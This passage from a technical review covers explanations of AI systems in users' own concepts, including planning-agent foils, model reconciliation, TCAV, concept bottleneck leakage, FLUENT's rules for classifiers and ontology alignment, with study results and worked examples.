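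High confidence also doesn't show how the agent made its decision. The system tests actions in the simulator, so its explanation describes the game, or the agent's model of the game. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent does not act according to its model, the explanation may lead users to place undeserved trust in the agent. The method can therefore be right about why a foil fails and still lack process faithfulness.

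### Who read the explanations

Two user studies included a total of 100 students. In the first, participants saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. For foils that failed, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that identified only the action and the state in which it failed. For foils that cost too much, the main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the explanation in concepts to a list of each action's cost.

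In the appendix, the figure for cost explanations is 14 of 20 rather than 16. If people were choosing at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for 16 to 4. The preference for precondition explanations is clear either way. Participants were less sure that the explanations they chose were complete, rating them about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. A few wanted to know more, such as which actions would have worked in the failed state.

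These results measure how much people liked the explanations. The second study measured how understandable the explanations were by having people play the switch game themselves. In this version, a player who pushed the box with the switch off saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which concept was missing, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would supposedly focus on.

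| Explanation | People | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers had discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants did not report looking at the explanation. The size of the time difference is uncertain because the saliency group's average has a margin of about 62 seconds either way. A margin that wide implies some players went far past the three-minute limit, and a few very slow players could account for much of the difference.

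The highlighted region always included the switch but did not show the player what to do with it, whereas the sentence about the missing concept nearly did. So the study is good evidence that naming a condition helps more than highlighting part of a picture.

The researchers taught each group five concepts and quizzed them before they could play. The result shows that people can quickly learn and use a small vocabulary that came from somebody else, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach users new words. Since none of the participants supplied their own concepts, the result leaves open whether collecting each user's own words is worth the effort.

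### Asking for the missing concept

When every candidate has been ruled out, the system needs another concept. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues write that they know of no general method for teaching the concept to users who lack it. For users who know the concept but forgot to list it, they propose showing a pair of states.

The system shows the user pictures of two states, one in which the action failed and one in which it worked, and asks for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. A user who had never mentioned skulls would see the explorer beside a skull in the first picture and on an empty stretch of the same platform in the second, and would probably say "no skull next to him".

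The system then shows more states in which the action worked and asks whether the concept is present in those too. If the user finds one where it isn't, the concept cannot be the precondition, and the user has to suggest another. Otherwise the system keeps asking until the confidence is high enough.

The question is harder when the two pictures differ in many ways. If the second picture showed the explorer on the top platform holding the key, the user would have several differences to choose from, most of them irrelevant. The book therefore recommends pairs that look alike, perhaps with a saliency map as a hint. A working state with the same list of concepts as the failing one would be a good choice, since any difference the user sees must then be missing from the list. The book does not report testing the procedure with people.

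Once a user has named a concept, the system also needs a classifier for it. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) measured how many labels that might take. Its system, PRESCA, learns a new concept so that a user can tell an agent what to avoid, in this case a storage area in a game similar to Minecraft. Random states rarely show the agent in the storage area, so PRESCA uses a related concept it already knows to find examples. The agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside the storage area, so the moments just before it gets one are good places to look.

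Even with this shortcut, learning one concept took 303 labels, or about a quarter of an hour at three seconds each, and about 380 labels when the known concept was less closely related. A simulated user gave all the answers and made no mistakes. Soni and colleagues keep each learned concept for later users, which spreads the labeling work across users, but later users get the first user's meaning of the word.

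A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could do some of this work. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), such a model judges whether each concept is true, false or unknown in a picture, so nobody has to label hundreds of states. The method treats "unknown" as false. That would be risky in an elimination search, because an unclear picture of a working state would count against the right concept.

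A model could compare the two states instead of the user, as GPT-5 did for Yang and colleagues. *VisualPredicator* (2024) reported that models at the time often had trouble identifying the differences between such states. Newer models are better at this, but the user may still not have a word for a difference that the model finds.

### Correcting the user's model

The user who suggests walking through a skull has a mistaken idea of how the game works. Planning researchers call correcting such ideas **model reconciliation**. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of changes to the user's model of the task. The explanation is complete if the agent's plan is the best possible one under the changed model.

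Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan for delivering a block is to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. Somebody who thinks the robot can move in any posture will see the tuck as a wasted step. The person's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
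- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Telling the person the first fact is enough, since the tuck then looks necessary and the plan looks best. Telling them only the second would make things worse, because they still wouldn't know that tucking lowers the torso and would think the robot's plan could not work. The algorithm finds the shortest complete explanation by starting with the person's model, making one correction at a time, and checking after each whether the robot's plan has become the best one.

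The shortest explanation leaves the other two gaps in place, which can cause problems later. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a correction that explains one plan can no longer be enough once the person learns more about the robot. They also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the person learns next.

People seem to adjust the length of an explanation to the situation. In a 2018 study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 22 students to explain routes through a disaster site to a teammate with a faulty map. Students who were free to explain as they liked mostly corrected every difference between the maps, while those asked to be brief mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. More students thought these corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and many added notes in their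 own words. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that when there are several shortest explanations, users do not value them equally.

The original method assumes that the system has the user's model and that both use the same vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues drop both assumptions. They describe their method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty, so every explanation adds a fact. The system therefore doesn't have to find out what the user believes, but it also can't distinguish a user who has never thought about the switch from one who is convinced that it opens a door.

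In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer from the user's question how the user's understanding differs from the robot's model. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", the language model matches the phrase to the robot's own symbol, green_mug. It then checks whether the robot's model includes such an object, whether the robot can currently detect one, and whether the action has an unmet precondition.

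The system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79 per cent of the time. Many of the errors came from the robot's names for things. For example, its symbol for the kitchen cabinet was ikea_bagganas, after the product, and the language model sometimes took this to mean an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on preconditions to 92 per cent. The precondition test covered only 11 situations, each run three times, and Besch and colleagues have yet to do a user study. Their approach also needs a robot whose symbols already correspond to everyday concepts, so it can correct mismatched names but can't add distinctions that the robot's symbols don't make.

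The user can also correct the robot. If the robot reports that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system changes the robot's record and offers the blocked action again. This helps when the robot's camera caused the error. But for preconditions, the system appears to accept the user's correction without checking the scene again, so a mistaken user could introduce an error into the record.

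## Finding a user's concepts inside an image classifier

Besch and colleagues' robot already had a symbol for the mug when the user asked about it, but a neural network that classifies photographs has no symbols to look up. It turns pixels into successive layers of activations, then into a score for each class, such as zebra or fire engine. To explain such a network in a user's concepts, researchers have searched for the concepts among the activations, built networks that must base their predictions on named concepts, and matched experts' rules to a network's answers without looking inside it.

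### A direction for stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets users define a concept by example. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's zebra score, a user collects pictures of striped things, which the method contrasts with random pictures. Thirty pictures of each concept from an image search were enough for the researchers to find that arms mattered more to one network's "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried.

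The method runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. It then fits a flat boundary between the two groups and takes the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This direction, v, is the concept activation vector. For a zebra picture x, let f(x) be the activations in that layer and h the rest of the network's calculation of the zebra score. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

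S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation rises. A positive S(x) means that a small step in the striped direction would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this is true:

TCAV = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures).

Here is an invented case with only two activations in the layer, five zebra pictures and v = (0.6, 0.8).

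| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity S(x) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | yes |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | no |

The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. Picture 2 counts as much as picture 1, although stripes affect its score only a tenth as much.

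Even pictures with nothing in common yield a direction, so a high score can be an accident. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless direction. This check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer. With 500 runs, though, even a negligible effect will pass. An average of 0.52, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across runs, would be more than four standard errors from 0.5.

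One of the paper's applications comes close to describing where a system fails. A network graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and it often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, the TCAV score was high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. The doctor working with the researchers said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at level 1. She could understand the explanation because it used her own diagnostic terms.

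### Present but unused

A network can represent a concept without using it. Suppose that in the same two-number layer, the direction (0.8, −0.6) perfectly separates pictures with grass from pictures without it, and that the gradient of the zebra score is (0.6, 0.8) in every zebra picture. The zebra score's sensitivity to grass is then 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A detector trained on this layer would recognise grass every time, but adding a little more grass would not change the zebra score. In the Atari and Sokoban games, a concept classifier only had to recognise its concept, because the simulator showed whether the concept mattered, but there is no such simulator for an image classifier.

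A direction can also pick up more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a direction for "CEO", pictures of pinstripes ranked highest. A user who relied on that direction might mistake the network's response to a suit for a response to the person's job.

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The better a network did, the more it must have relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. This is encouraging, but a caption and a cucumber are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts a user might care about.

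Fifty people then looked at saliency maps for some of the same networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study is evidence against saliency maps, but none of the participants saw TCAV scores, so it does not show whether people would have understood TCAV any better.

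### Taking the concept away

TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step along a direction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not show whether the concept was necessary or sufficient for the prediction. The paper tests both by erasing concepts from the activations and checking whether the prediction changes.

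Erasing concepts one at a time can miss some that the network relies on. If a network can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its mane, erasing just one of them doesn't change the prediction, so a user might conclude that the network relies on neither. Erasing both does change the prediction. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of minimal set. The first kind is just enough to keep the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. The second is just enough to change the prediction when erased. In the zebra example, the stripes alone and the mane alone are each a set of the first kind, and the stripes and mane together are a set of the second.

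Users of this method can type their concepts instead of collecting pictures, because it gets the direction for each concept from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For some correctly classified ships, keeping only "harbour" was enough to preserve the classification, and for some deer, keeping only "forest" was. The classifier may be relying on the background, or the "harbour" direction may also include features of ships, since CLIP learned "harbour" from captioned pictures, many of which presumably contain ships.

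The results also depend on how cleanly a concept can be erased. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures may change other concepts too. They also assume that putting a concept back never turns the network away from its original answer, and they report some experimental support for this. Under that assumption, one test is enough to show that a single concept in a vocabulary of 21 is sufficient. Otherwise, they would have to test all combinations of the other 20, about a million.

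*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) removes a concept from the picture itself by blacking out the region where it appears, then measures the fall in the predicted probability as a share of the original. If hiding the stripes lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.80 to 0.20, the stripes get a weight of 0.75. Photographs rarely contain blacked-out patches, so part of the fall may be caused by the patch rather than the missing concept.

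Changing a concept is harder than hiding it, because other things may have to change with it. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, handle this with a causal model of the concepts. If age affects hair colour in the model, for example, making a face older may also turn its hair grey. They then calculate a probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding a concept to a picture with neither the concept nor the prediction would produce the prediction. If adding glasses to 100 such faces produced the prediction for 30, the probability would be 0.3. Somebody has to supply the causal model, and a user who imagines different causes will misread the number. Bjøru and colleagues therefore insist that people interpret an explanation under the assumptions used to produce it.

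Elisha and colleagues also ran a user study in which 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five concept explanations matched it. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, 58 per cent with one older method and 34 per cent with another, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This shows people could recognise the concepts, but nobody had to predict what the classifier would do. A language model had proposed the concepts, so they were not the participants' own.

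In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let a user supply any list of concepts. They then search for combinations of these concepts, such as "white cat or dog", that match the parts of an image where a single unit of the network is active. Their participants only rated how well the explanations fitted.

### Whose pictures, and how many concepts

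Two people may choose different pictures for the same word. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier using two standard collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. For a hockey arena, the main concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, the main concepts included "dog" with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12 per cent of pictures, but not with ADE20k, where they appear in 0.5 per cent.

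The researchers also fitted TCAV directions for 32 concepts in both collections. The directions generally detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Some of the difference may be arbitrary, because many directions can separate the same pictures when a layer has hundreds of activations. Either way, two users who agree on what "dog" means could get different explanations of the same network.

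Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants to find out how many concepts people can handle. Some saw a photograph and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it contained. A formula that approximated the classifier then turned the ticks into a score for each of four classes, and the class with the highest score counted as the participant's prediction. Others saw ten example pictures for each class and no concepts.

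| Explanation | Seconds per picture | Concepts recognised (%) | Predictions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

Each group had roughly 30 people, so the gap between 60.0 and 64.8 per cent could easily be chance. The researchers used only photographs for which the formula gave the classifier's answer when applied to the dataset's own concept labels, so anyone who ticked exactly what the annotators had ticked would have scored 100 per cent. In the group that scored 64.8, more than a third of the predictions were therefore wrong solely because participants and annotators disagreed about what was in the picture, even though the concepts were ordinary ones such as "bed" and "lamp".

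Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. That limit rests more on how many concepts people say they will accept than on evidence that understanding fails beyond that number. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 per cent of people chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Recognition got steadily worse as the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, but the accuracy of predictions hardly changed. No group attempted the recognition task with 64 concepts.

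Another result casts doubt on whether networks use such concepts to recognise a scene. The main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. If the network can recognise a bathroom more reliably than a toilet, it probably doesn't identify the bathroom by first detecting the toilet.

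### Predicting through named concepts

One response is to use a concept bottleneck model, which first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class using only those scores. Given a photograph of a bird, it might score "curved beak" at 0.9 and "red wing" at 0.1, then predict the species from those scores. A user who can see a red wing can correct the second score, and the model will recalculate the species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models were about as accurate as ordinary ones and that corrections could substantially improve their accuracy.

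The usual test set is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, three and a half times the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. They also found that the concepts were far harder to learn than the species. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the median score was 2.3 for a concept and 65.9 for a species. Bottleneck models do well at identifying the birds, even though a model that really had to rely on such concepts should struggle.

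**Leakage** occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it names. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, and a model scores "curved beak" at about 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage of the model can tell the species apart using a threshold of 0.94. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is difficult to detect because it does not lower accuracy.

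Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much the concepts alone could explain by giving several classifiers the annotators' labels for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. In the terms used for the boxes in the garage, the species are not expressible in this vocabulary as the annotators applied it. The researchers then trained a standard bottleneck and a concept embedding model on the same labels. The embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score.

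| What predicts the species | Standard bottleneck (% correct) | Embedding model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 58.2 | 67.5 |
| Its concept scores alone | 57.2 | 52.2 |
| Its scores, rounded to present or absent | 52.1 | 38.8 |

The embedding model loses 15 points when it can use only its scores, so part of its reasoning bypasses the scores a user can read. It loses another 13 when the scores are rounded, because their decimals held hidden information, as in the beak example. The standard bottleneck loses little at either step but still does much better than 37.5. Some of that excess may be legitimate, because a single paid annotator labelled each photograph and a network may be more accurate than a hurried person. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37 per cent as the middle of a plausible range, not as a ceiling.

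The researchers also examined where in the picture the information came from. Most published models train on simplified labels that give every bird of a species the same list of concepts, whatever the photograph shows. These labels match the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, so a model that matches the simplified labels 95 per cent of the time must often be reporting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture. When the researchers restricted each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy of identifying species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent.

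Even the restricted model did not always base its concept scores on the right part of the image. After training on the simplified labels, it mostly based its scores for body, wing and tail concepts on the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs made this much less common. In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its answer about the species changed in 19 per cent of cases. A high score for "red wing" in such a model therefore does not show that the model used the wing to produce it.

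### Measuring and tolerating leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a widely used measure of leakage. It calculates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's true value does, then averages this excess over all concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measure to four kinds of model. The standard bottleneck scored 0.05, the embedding model 0.10, a probabilistic version 0.11 and ECBM only 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which also makes its concept scores the worst of the four as explanations of the prediction.

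Training can reduce leakage without removing it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a penalty that lowered one measure of leakage by 30 per cent, from 0.208 to 0.145. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a proof that shows why accuracy alone is weak evidence that a bottleneck uses the concepts it names. If flat boundaries can separate the classes using a network's internal numbers, then randomly chosen directions will very probably separate them too, once the number of directions is proportional to the number of internal numbers. A designer could name those random directions after parts of a bird, and the bottleneck would still be accurate.

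*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless, and even necessary when the list of concepts is too short to determine the answer. The argument requires the model to keep all the relevant information from the image, and to keep its information about each concept in the part of the model that a user's correction changes.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions are not enough. Even when the second holds exactly and the first almost exactly, correcting a concept can make predictions worse by any amount. Suppose a detector regularly misses red wings in shade, and the rest of the model has learned that "no red wing" together with a certain pattern of shade means a red-winged blackbird. If a user corrects "no red wing" to "red wing",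 the model receives a combination that did not occur in training and may predict another species.

The experiments used 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and models with some extra, unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The models had been trained to do well once every concept was correct, but in 91.2 per cent of the sequences the predictions were at some point worse on average than with no corrections. The average rise in the training loss at the worst point was small, at 0.0054, about a quarter of the rise that correcting every concept caused in models without this training. Adding a penalty for any single correction that made predictions worse reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy.

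Those simulated corrections were always right, but a real user working through a list of 50 concepts would probably make some mistakes. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants missed between 28 and 43 per cent of the concepts in a picture.

### An entomologist's rules

Experts often identify things by rules in which the absence of a feature may matter as much as its presence. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which explains a trained classifier's answers with such rules. In the main example, a bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs, while a "hairy leg bee" has both the fuzzy body and the dense hair.

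FLUENT needs a detector for each concept and a record of how often each detector, and the classifier itself, makes each kind of mistake. It gives every rule r the score

w(r) = P(classifier's answer | class of r) × Σ Π P(detector's answer | c) × P(c).

The product runs over the concepts in the rule. Here c is the true state of a concept, present or absent, and P(c) is how common that state is. The sum runs over every combination of states that satisfies the rule. The rule "spots or stripes", for example, has three such combinations. FLUENT then divides each score by the total for all the rules and selects the rule with the largest result.

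In an invented example, moths of kind A have spots but no feathered antennae, and moths of kind B have both. Each feature is present half the time. The classifier labels 90 per cent of true As and 20 per cent of true Bs as A. The spot detector detects 90 per cent of spots. The antenna detector detects 95 per cent of feathered antennae but also fires on 10 per cent of plain ones. For one photograph, the classifier outputs A and both detectors fire.

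| Evidence | Rule for A | Rule for B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Spots detected | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Feathered antennae detected | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 |
| Score (product) | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Share of the total | 0.32 | 0.68 |

FLUENT selects the rule for B because the antenna detector is more reliable than the classifier in this case. FLUENT does not change the classifier's answer, so the user would see the label A explained by a rule for B.

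The share of 0.68 is not quite the probability that the rule is correct. FLUENT scores a rule using only the detectors for the concepts it mentions, so each extra concept multiplies the score by another number below 1. If every detector were no better than a coin flip, the score would be multiplied by 1/4 for a rule with two concepts and by 1/16 for a rule with four. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can favour shorter rules. In the bee test, the rule for green metallic sweat bees mentions four concepts and the other two rules mention two each.

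FLUENT shows what a word means by highlighting the patch of the photograph whose removal most lowers the concept detector's score. For a feature that should be absent, such as dense leg hair, it highlights the hair in a similar picture of a bee that has it. This is a sensible way to help a beginner who has never looked at a bee's legs. However, the highlight shows only what the concept detector responds to, not what the classifier used.

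### Faithful to the bee or to the classifier

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained networks. On artificial pictures with three classes and two rules for each, the best network led to the right rule 96.7 per cent of the time. Accurate classification did not guarantee the right rule. Two versions of one network both identified the class more than 94 per cent of the time, but one led to the right rule in 93.7 per cent of cases and the other in 54.0 per cent, about what guessing between the right class's two rules would give. The second version's concept detectors were right only 57 per cent of the time.

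On photographs of bees, the selected rule was right between 43.8 and 98.2 per cent of the time, depending on the network. These figures are hard to trust for two reasons, both of which Mirhaji and colleagues report. All 600 test photographs were also in the set used to measure the classifier's error rates. And the correct concepts came from a template for each group, much like the simplified labels for the birds, so a green metallic sweat bee counted as carrying pollen whether or not the photograph showed any.

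They also state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, which rules out process faithfulness. The rule could still have behavioural faithfulness if the class it implies matches the classifier's answer. The published accuracies set a minimum for how often the two disagree. If one is right on 85 per cent of the pictures and the other on 39 per cent, they must differ on at least 46 per cent.

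| Network and pictures | Classifier correct (%) | Rule's class correct (%) | Least disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, artificial | 39.0 | 85.3 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2, bees | 99.7 | 85.8 | 13.9 |
| Swin, bees | 99.7 | 98.2 | 1.5 |

For ResNet-50, the rules classify the pictures much more accurately than the classifier does, so they are a poor guide to the classifier's answers. They are usually right when it is wrong, so a user would learn little from them about where it fails. With Swin, the rule and the classifier disagree on at most 2.1 per cent of the bees, so the rule's class predicts the classifier's answer well. But some of this agreement is built in, because FLUENT already has the classifier's answer when it chooses the rule. The experiments did not test whether the rules would help someone predict the classifier's answer to a new photograph.

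FLUENT's confidence is not a reliable indicator of errors either. With ConvNeXt V2, it averaged 0.967 on the bees, but the selected rule was right 85.8 per cent of the time.

No users have tested the explanations. Mirhaji and colleagues report only automatic evaluations and suggest that later studies compare FLUENT with saliency maps, written explanations and no explanation at all. The results will depend on the task participants are given, because rules that correct the classifier would help them identify the next bee but could mislead them about the classifier's answer. For example, the rule for B would mislead anyone trying to predict how the classifier will label the moth.

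## Matching and repairing two sets of concepts

FLUENT's rules and detectors share one list of concepts, but a system and its user often already have separate vocabularies, and someone has to work out which terms correspond. Besch and colleagues did this by hand, with a short dictionary of their robot's names for things. Researchers in **ontology alignment** try to build such dictionaries automatically for much larger vocabularies.

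An **ontology** is a list of terms and the relations between them, above all which terms are kinds of others. One ontology of mouse anatomy has 2,744 terms, and one of human anatomy has 3,304. A **correspondence** links a term in one ontology to a term in another. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the two terms, the relation between them (same as, narrower than or broader than) and a confidence between 0 and 1. For a household robot, one correspondence might be (mug, cup, narrower than, 0.8), which means, with confidence 0.8, that everything the robot classes as a mug its owner would call a cup.

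Matching programs usually start with names and synonyms. They also compare neighbouring terms, because two terms with the same meaning should fall under similar broader terms. To score a program, researchers compare its matches with a reference list. Precision is the share of the program's matches that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the program found, and the F-score combines the two:

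F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a program proposes 80 matches, 60 of them correct, and the list has 100 correct matches, the program's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F-score is 0.67.

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's yearly comparison, the OAEI. A program that only matches identical names had a precision of 0.997 on the two anatomies but 0.76 on a set of ontologies about organising conferences. About a quarter of the identically named pairs in the conference ontologies were therefore not correct matches.

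The programs' confidence values don't help much in spotting wrong matches. Five of the seven programs in the conference test gave every match a confidence of 1. In another test, on vocabularies about reusing materials, all the matches to which a program called Matcha gave its highest confidence value were wrong.

### Which claims carry over

Even a correct match can produce a false capability claim. Suppose a robot's vocabulary contains "mug" and "container", while its owner uses "cup". Every mug is a cup, and every cup is a container. The table shows what the owner can conclude about cups from a claim in the robot's terms, assuming the house has at least one mug.

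| The robot's claim | If the claim is about mugs | If the claim is about containers |
|---|---|---|
| It lifts every one | It lifts some cups | It lifts every cup |
| It lifts some | It lifts some cups | Nothing follows |
| It lifts none | There are cups it cannot lift | It lifts no cups |
| There are some it cannot lift | There are cups it cannot lift | Nothing follows |

A translator that simply replaced "mug" with "cup" would turn "lifts every mug" into "lifts every cup", and the owner might end up with a broken teacup. It would also turn "lifts no mugs" into "lifts no cups", and the owner might hand-wash teacups that the robot could have handled.

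If two terms merely overlap, as "cup" and "fragile thing" do, the owner can conclude even less about cups from claims about fragile things. "Lifts every fragile thing" implies that the robot can lift some cups, and "lifts no fragile things" implies that there are cups it can't lift. Claims about some fragile things imply nothing about cups, because those things might all be vases.

Whether a broader term can safely replace a narrower one also depends on where the term appears in a capability description. Suppose the robot can reach a state with a mug in the dishwasher if there is a mug on the table. Replacing "mug" with "cup" is safe in the effect, since a mug in the dishwasher is also a cup in the dishwasher, but not in the condition, because the cup on the table might be a teacup. The replacement is safe in a negative condition. If the robot needs a sink with no mugs in it, a sink with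 no cups meets that condition because every mug is a cup.

A success rate for one concept gives only a range for a broader or narrower one. If the robot lifts 90 per cent of mugs, and 40 of the 100 cups in the house are mugs, it lifts 36 mugs and anywhere from none to all of the other 60 cups, so its success rate on cups is between 36 and 96 per cent. If instead the house has 100 containers, including 40 cups, and the robot lifts 90 of the containers, it fails on at most 10 cups and so lifts at least 75 per cent of them. The owner needs to know the proportions as well as how the concepts match to work out either range.

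### Matches that are not exact

Most OAEI tests score only "same as" matches. In 2025 the organisers added Beyond Equivalence, a test that includes broader, narrower and overlapping terms. Half of its data comes from the classification schemes that companies use to catalogue products. Of the 19,620 reference matches for one pair of schemes, only 255 are exact, 1,627 link a broader term to a narrower one, and 17,738 link terms that overlap.

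None of the five programs tested averaged an F-score above 0.10 on the product schemes. The best score on any single pair of schemes was 0.44, and almost two-thirds of that pair's reference matches are exact. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when the narrower terms under two matches overlap, even if the program gave the wrong relation. By that measure, no program averaged above 0.13 on the product schemes. The lenient measure would be a poor guide for capability claims anyway, because the relation determines what a user can conclude.

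The direction of a match is easy to get wrong. The organisers' report uses the symbol ≤ for "superclass" in its text and for "subclass" in its table of datasets. Anyone who confused the two in a robot's vocabulary would read the wrong column of the table about cups.

### A user who makes mistakes

A program can also ask a person about the matches it is unsure of. The interactive track of the OAEI tests this with a simulated user, which looks up each answer in the reference list but gives the wrong one with a fixed probability, the error rate. Up to three pairs with terms in common can be judged as a single question. ALIN and LogMap took part in 2025. The organisers ran each program ten times at every error rate, and the table gives the average F-scores.

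| Who checks the matches | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy | ALIN, conferences | LogMap, conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| User who is never wrong | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| User wrong 10% of the time | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| User wrong 20% of the time | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| User wrong 30% of the time | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.574 | 0.680 |

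A perfect user improves the performance of both programs, but a user who is wrong 30 per cent of the time makes both perform worse than they do with no user. The errors reduce ALIN's performance more, especially on the conference ontologies, where it asked about more than twice as many pairs as LogMap did.

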